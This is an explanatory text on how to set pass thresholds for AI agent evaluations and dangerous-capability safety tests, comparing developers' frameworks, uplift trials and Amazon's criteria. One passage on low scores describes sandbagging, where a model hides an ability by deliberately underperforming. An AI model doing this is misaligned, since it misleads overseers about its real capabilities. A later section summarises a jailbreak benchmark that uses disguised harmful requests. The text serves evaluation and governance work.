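A suite threshold of 60% becomes easier or harder to reach when the tasks change. Examiners who write new questions solve the same problem by equating, which means adjusting the cut score so that it requires the same ability as before. Equating is fairly easy with agents, because an evaluator can run the same agent on both suites without it remembering the first. If several agents near the threshold average 61% on the old tasks and 53% on the new ones, the threshold should fall from 60% to about 52%.

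If the old agents are no longer available, the evaluator can keep an anchor set of tasks that appear in both suites. Suppose last year's agents averaged 50% on both the anchors and the other old tasks, and this year's agents average 70% on the anchors and 60% on the new tasks. The agents have improved, but the new tasks are harder than the old ones, so a threshold of 60% on the old tasks corresponds to about 50% on the new ones.

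Using anchor tasks to adjust the threshold works only if the anchors stay equally difficult. If they leak into a model's training data, the model will do better on them than on the new tasks. The evaluator will then wrongly conclude that the new tasks are harder, and will lower the threshold. Rewriting the anchors to prevent this can also change their difficulty. Peh and colleagues warn that changes in wording or detail that make no difference to people can affect how well an AI does, so evaluators need to test each new version.

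When the grader changes, the anchor should instead be a fixed set of deliverables that both graders score. If 50 archived heat pump reports average 15.5 points with the old grader and 16.5 with the new one, the cut score should rise from 16 to 17. The evaluator should also check reports near the cut score separately, because a new grader may be lenient only with weak work.

Archived deliverables are a misleading reference point when the facts they depend on change. As the cited web pages changed, the mean score of EverydayBench's fixed outputs fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30 days.

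Lowering the 85% cutoff by seven or eight points to compensate for these figures would be a mistake, because the old outputs had gone out of date and the standard for new work had barely changed. When Huang and colleagues ran three agents again 30 days apart and scored each set of outputs promptly, they found no systematic decline, and the agents kept the same order.

Evaluators can tell these causes apart by saving the cited pages along with the outputs. If the scores fall even when the grader reads the saved pages, the grader has changed and the cut score needs adjusting. If they fall only when it reads the live pages, the pages have changed since the agent cited them and the cut score should stay the same.

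## Thresholds in safety evaluations

The consultancy hopes that an agent will pass its test, but an evaluator who tests whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon hopes that it will fail, because success would mean the model is dangerous. AI developers run such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on who can use it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. A rule-out threshold is a test score below which evaluators conclude that the ability is absent.

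### What changes when success signals danger

In these tests, a borderline model is just capable enough to cause serious harm. Missing such a model is usually the worse error. As with accepting reports, the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 1%.

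Finding no evidence of danger isn't enough to show that a model is safe. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a test of hacking skills. With 95% confidence, we can say only that its true success rate is below 26%. Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that figure down to 1%.

A low score can also reflect weak testing. The consultancy can judge an agent by the reports it produces under normal conditions, but an attacker may try harder than the evaluator did. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated company network, where an agent has to complete 32 steps to finish an attack. Models got further when they could process more text, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails the test might succeed if it could process more text, so a threshold has to state the text limit it applies to.

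The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice at leading AI developers, gives two more explanations for a low score. The model may refuse to answer, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusals are easy to see, and evaluators can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answer as one that lacks it. Evaluators can look for a gap between a model's scores on dangerous tasks and on harmless tasks that need the same skills, but finding no gap doesn't prove that the model was trying.

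### From a worded threshold to a test score

A capability threshold is a performance standard that describes a dangerous level of ability, so it needs a cut score before it can be applied to test results. Experts first describe how people could use a model to cause a particular harm. Evaluators then choose relevant tests and decide which results would rule out that level of ability. After the tests, someone at the AI company judges the results and decides on safeguards.

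The Forum describes three ways to test. The one that requires the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. This comparison helps little when the new model is the developer's most capable yet.

Evaluators can instead test a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as practical laboratory work. A low score rules out the danger only if attackers need that skill. The most direct option is to simulate a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a series of steps with and without the model.

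Anthropic set a numerical threshold in advance for its trials of biological uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. The uplift ratio is the average score of people who use the model divided by the average score of people who don't. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, both just below the threshold of 2. They don't say why Anthropic chose 2.

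A ratio is a poor measure of danger by itself. A model that raises the average score from 10% to 20% produces the same ratio as one that raises it from 45% to 90%, though the second result is far more worrying. If people without the model average 60%, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, so no model could reach a threshold of 2.

The trials are also small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, presumably from a different trial, with eight to ten people per group. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The two results for Opus 4 are on opposite sides of the threshold.

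Suppose ten people working without a model average 30% and ten working with one average 59%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The ratio of the averages is 1.97, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. Evaluators who want to rule out a ratio of 2 should therefore require the top of the interval to be below 2, not just the estimate.

Companies have sometimes added safeguards without proof of danger. Anterola and colleagues report that, as a precaution, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.

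### How the companies' frameworks differ

Each large developer publishes its capability thresholds in a framework. The table summarizes the chemical, biological and cyber thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Anterola and colleagues quote. OpenAI describes two levels, High for an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open new routes.

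| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
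| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that can replace the scarce specialists such work requires | Critical: help for experts, or a model that does all the work itself | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

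None of these thresholds contains a test score. Words such as "significant" and "severe" leave much to the judgment of the company that applies them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores involve judgment and measure what companies have written rather than what they do.

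The frameworks also use different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools that novices had in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and Amazon's criteria, which Gupta and colleagues helped to develop, use whatever is publicly available now. If public tools improve each year, a model could offer less uplift over them each year even as its users become more dangerous. Parity with professionals has a similar problem, because the professional standard changes while the work stays the same. A fixed baseline avoids this, though evaluators can't easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group.

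Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold had a visible effect in April 2026. On the simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anterola and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

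Anthropic attaches a number to its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained so far without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible main cause. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for all companies of five times the trend for three months. Progress at twice the trend for a year and at five times the trend for three months both add 12 months of extra progress. But the faster rate takes more advanced abilities, so a company could cross Anthropic's threshold well before the proposed minimum applied.

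### Naming the tests in advance

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues reported that Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company instead makes that judgment for each model. According to Anthropic's list of changes, this shift came in October 2024, when the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold.

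Anthropic gave two reasons for not specifying its tests in advance: predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold requires, and the most accurate tests change too often for the company's board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic repeats that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations it will use. GovAI, an AI governance research group, is sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the February 2026 rewrite. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

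The history of biological tests supports this argument. On one test of practical virology knowledge, experts score about 22% and the best models about 52%. A cut score at the expert level would already have classified these models as dangerous, yet trials that covered more of the process found low and uncertain uplift. On other tests, models now score so high that the results can't distinguish a new model from an old one. A company that had committed to thresholds on those tests in 2023 would now have to ignore its own rule or apply one it knew to be wrong.

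Expert judgment can also lead to earlier action. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on several days of evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it stated that the model met the Critical threshold (*Safety overview*, 2026). Waiting for a firm result could have delayed the stricter rules by almost four weeks.

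A company can reinterpret a threshold after it sees the results. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 and many earlier models would meet its threshold for novel weapons if readers took the words "at face value". It considered that reading too literal and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. In May it rewrote the threshold to match the risk it had in mind. The new wording may well be better, and Anthropic published the change. But when a company changes a threshold after its models have met the old wording, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected the threshold or relaxed it.

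A company could commit to a threshold in advance and still leave room for expert judgment. Before it tests each new model, it could write down which results would rule out a dangerous capability, then replace outdated tests when the next model arrives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report what results would have changed their conclusions. If experts overrule the threshold, they should explain why, as a licensing board does when it departs from its panel's recommendation. They should also need stronger evidence to remove safeguards than to add them.

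OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release.

### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to replace words like "severe" with an amount of harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h). The extra harm from AI is the difference between the totals with and without it:

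extra harm = sum of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success cause $20 million of harm. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million.

Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for who can use the model. If restricting access to vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth of its level under public access, the extra harm in the example falls to $2.5 million. The same ability can therefore be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable on a public website, but a capability threshold that ignores access is the same for both.

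A model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an estimated $67.9 billion of extra harm from cyberattacks per year if the public had access to it. For comparison, California law uses a figure of $1 billion for the damage from a single catastrophic incident. To bring the estimated annual harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access.

These results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Total harm from cybercrime without AI is estimated at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the estimate of extra harm rises from about $14 billion to $136 billion, and the exposure a company could allow falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, which they call illustrative, and left out AI's benefits to defenders. They are confident only that the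 extra harm from public access would exceed $1 billion, which holds throughout the range.

In principle, a regulator could derive a cut score from the amount of harm it would tolerate. If it would tolerate $5 million of extra harm in the example, total harm could be at most $25 million. With 1,500 attempts and $1 million of harm per success, the success rate could be at most 1.7%. The evaluator would then need to know which test score corresponds to a 1.7% success rate against real targets, and nobody has measured that.

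Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed minimum for cyber on this calculation. They would require safeguards once a model's rate of finishing the whole attack on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget and a preset number of attempts. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had finished the attack, and they state that the rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. This threshold is easier to defend than a 5% success rate, but it marks a change in what models can do rather than the point where harm becomes intolerable.

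The requirement that the lower end of an exact confidence interval be above zero is meant to keep one lucky success from triggering safeguards. It fails to do so because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. With one success in ten attempts, for example, it is 0.25%. Triggering safeguards after a single success may be the right policy when missing a danger would be so harmful, but the interval adds no protection against luck. The number of attempts matters more. A model with a true success rate of 5% would show no successes in 60% of ten-attempt tests, but in only 8% of 50-attempt tests.

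For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues do not set a numerical threshold. No existing test is at once hard enough for current models, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole process. Experts can estimate how much a model would help at each stage, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no outcomes to check those estimates against. Cyber estimates, by contrast, can draw on records of real attacks.

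They describe the rule they would use if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. The rule would require safeguards if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, meaning there was more than a 10% chance of uplift above that ratio. The uplift would also have to come at stages that still hold attackers back, since help with steps that are already easy would add little danger.

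### Amazon's Threshold Exceedance Criteria

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested a model before its release by having non-experts write plans for simulated attacks. They defined non-experts by education. In chemistry, for example, participants needed at least one college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. This solves part of the borderline problem, because experts can judge plans written by real people at that level instead of having to imagine such people.

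The study had 527 usable participants or teams in three groups:

1. The crossover group wrote a plan with ordinary internet access, then revised it on a second day with the model.
2. The control group wrote a plan with internet access only.
3. The treatment group used the model from the start.

Comparing the treatment group with people who had only the internet shows whether the model helps create a plan, and comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps improve one. The second comparison can't rule out that people would have improved their plans on a second day without the model, because no group worked a second day without it.

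Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Two technical experts and two experts on security operations scored each plan, and another expert joined if their scores were far apart. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one measure improved by at least 10% of its scale in both comparisons, and both improvements were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

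They added three criteria. Experts had to rate at least 10% of the model's sampled conversations as expert-level instruction, and more than 70% of the model-assisted plans had to involve technical instruction from the model. The third criterion was the chance that a plan would work, with cut scores based on the share of known past plots that had got as far. The table shows the cut scores for delivering a weapon, alongside the lower of the two expert groups' average ratings for the plans.

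| Domain | Past plots that reached delivery | Cut score | Average rating of model-assisted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 214 of 387 | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 23 of 89 | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 3 of 42 | 7% | 23% |

The nuclear cut score of 17% came from a different kind of record, and the plans averaged 8%. Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

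This is one of the most explicit decision rules for a safety evaluation. A critic can dispute any part of it, and an independent group could repeat the study. The historical cut scores are harder to justify. The more often past attackers succeeded, the more effective a plan must be to count as dangerous. For example, the chemical plans' rating of 11% would have exceeded the radiological cut score. Past success rates also describe attackers with many levels of skill and don't indicate how much additional success society should tolerate.

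Some of these rates rest on very few cases. The radiological rate of 3 in 42 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 19.5%. The plans' rating of 23% is above that range, so this verdict is fairly secure. No biological plot in the records caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based the cut score for mass casualties on the four that caused ten or more. Technical experts gave the biological plans an average chance of 2.6%, and operational experts gave them 19.6%. The cut score was 4%, so the plans fell below it only because the lower rating was used.

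The rule also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Suppose experts rate plans on a 100-point measure with a standard deviation of 20, and 45 people with the model average six points more than 90 people without it. The difference isn't statistically significant and is below 10 points, so evaluators following the rule would conclude that there is no material uplift. But the 95% confidence interval for the gain extends to about 13 points. To rule out a gain of 10 points at the same confidence level, the evaluators should require an observed gain of less than about 2.8 points.

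Correcting for multiple tests makes it even more likely that an evaluation will miss a danger. With 20 measures, a gain would need to be about 11 points to be significant, and a model with a true gain of 10 points on one measure would reach that threshold only 39% of the time. Such corrections suit researchers who want to avoid reporting a false discovery, but in a safety evaluation a false alarm is less harmful than a missed danger.

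Requiring a model to exceed every criterion before it is judged dangerous has the same effect, because in this study one reassuring result is enough to clear it. Requiring client reports to meet every criterion is protective, since one serious fault is enough to reject a report. If each of four criteria had an independent 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model, all four would detect it only 66% of the time. Amazon was more cautious in practice, since it also added safeguards where results came close to the thresholds for material uplift, but it would be better for the rule to require this.

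### Keeping the violation threshold outside the grader

Safeguards need their own thresholds, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the request is disguised. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models resist such disguises, called jailbreaks. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in disguised forms, and had AI graders judge the responses.

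The benchmark separates scoring from the verdict. Graders score how far a response makes harmful conduct seem acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. A threshold for each kind of hazard then determines whether those scores amount to a violation. Those responsible for policy can therefore set a stricter threshold for weapons than for defamation, or change one later, without retraining the graders. If a grader issued only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", the threshold it applied would be hidden.

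Separate scores also make it easier to see why a verdict is wrong. Maple and colleagues compared the AI graders with people and found that the graders tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Recalibrating the graders against human scores would correct this. Relaxing the violation threshold might produce the right number of violations, but it would let through some responses the policy is supposed to forbid.

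Overall, graders marked 11.1% of responses to plain requests and 18.7% of responses to disguised ones as unsafe. If they caught every unsafe response but also flagged 5% of safe ones, the true rates would be about 6.4% and 14.4%, and the gap would grow only from 7.6 to 8.0 points. Over-strict graders would therefore have little effect on an estimate of how much jailbreaks weaken a model, but they could easily push a model over a limit of 10% unsafe responses.

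### Which standard-setting methods carry over

Methods based on finished work suit both the plans in Amazon's study and records of what an agent did in a test. Experts could sort these into harmless, borderline and dangerous without seeing the scores, and the organizers could fit a logistic curve to the verdicts. They should set the cut score below the point where half the plans are dangerous, though they might use that midpoint for market reports. If the verdicts followed the same curve as the heat pump verdicts, half the plans would be dangerous at a score of 15.7, and 5% would be dangerous at 13.4. A panel can be confident about such a low point only if it judges many plans near it.

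This method depends on experts being able to recognize a dangerous plan by reading it, because nobody can carry out the plans to check. In Amazon's study, the technical and operational experts disagreed widely about the same biological plans, so organizers should publish each group's cut score as well as the average.

Task ratings suit cyber tests because evaluators can arrange the tasks from easy to hard. A panel could mark the easiest task that would let an unskilled attacker do serious damage. Judging what an attack requires is easier than predicting how a barely dangerous model would perform, as panelists do in the Angoff method. The evaluators would also need a low response probability, as in Irregular's capability levels, because an attacker can try again.

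The panel should score outcomes rather than average progress. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated network, but Mythos Preview finished the attack three times as often. If the threshold for concern had been an average of 23 steps, both models would have been cleared despite this difference.

Neither approach can determine how much risk to accept. A microbiologist can judge whether a plan would work, and a security expert can judge what a completed attack would allow, but neither can determine from that expertise whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is worth a model's benefits. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a tolerable probability, which a threshold also needs. A body that answers to the people who would bear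 the harm should make that choice.

### Who should set the line

A developer loses money if its model crosses a capability threshold, because it has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay the release. Even sincere employees may therefore find reassuring evidence more convincing than worrying evidence. But they often know best how to get the most out of the model, so a panel can't simply exclude them.

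Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts write its risk reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends largely on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and they shouldn't depend on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

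These rules would suit a standard-setting panel, but the reviewers don't set the threshold. Anthropic is only required to use them when the Trust asks, or when a report on a model that has crossed Anthropic's AI research threshold leaves out important information. They also receive the report after the executives approve it, although Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

Other companies' frameworks offered even less independent scrutiny in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks included no commitment to internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that different staff assess a model and develop it. Separating them helps, but both groups still work for a company that wants to release the model.

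A better arrangement would divide the work as licensing bodies do. Independent experts would judge the plans or tasks and recommend a cut score. The developer's staff would explain the model and help test it at its full capability, but would have no vote. A regulator or another public body would decide how much risk to accept and adopt the threshold before testing. Anthropic itself writes that third parties would probably be best placed to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

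Panelists who are independent of the developer can still have conflicts of interest. A biosecurity specialist whose research funding depends on concern about AI may set a lower threshold than one without that interest, and a competitor's employee may want the model delayed. The organizers should therefore publish the panelists' funding and first judgments. They should also choose the panel themselves, because a company that can pick among qualified experts can influence the threshold through its selection.
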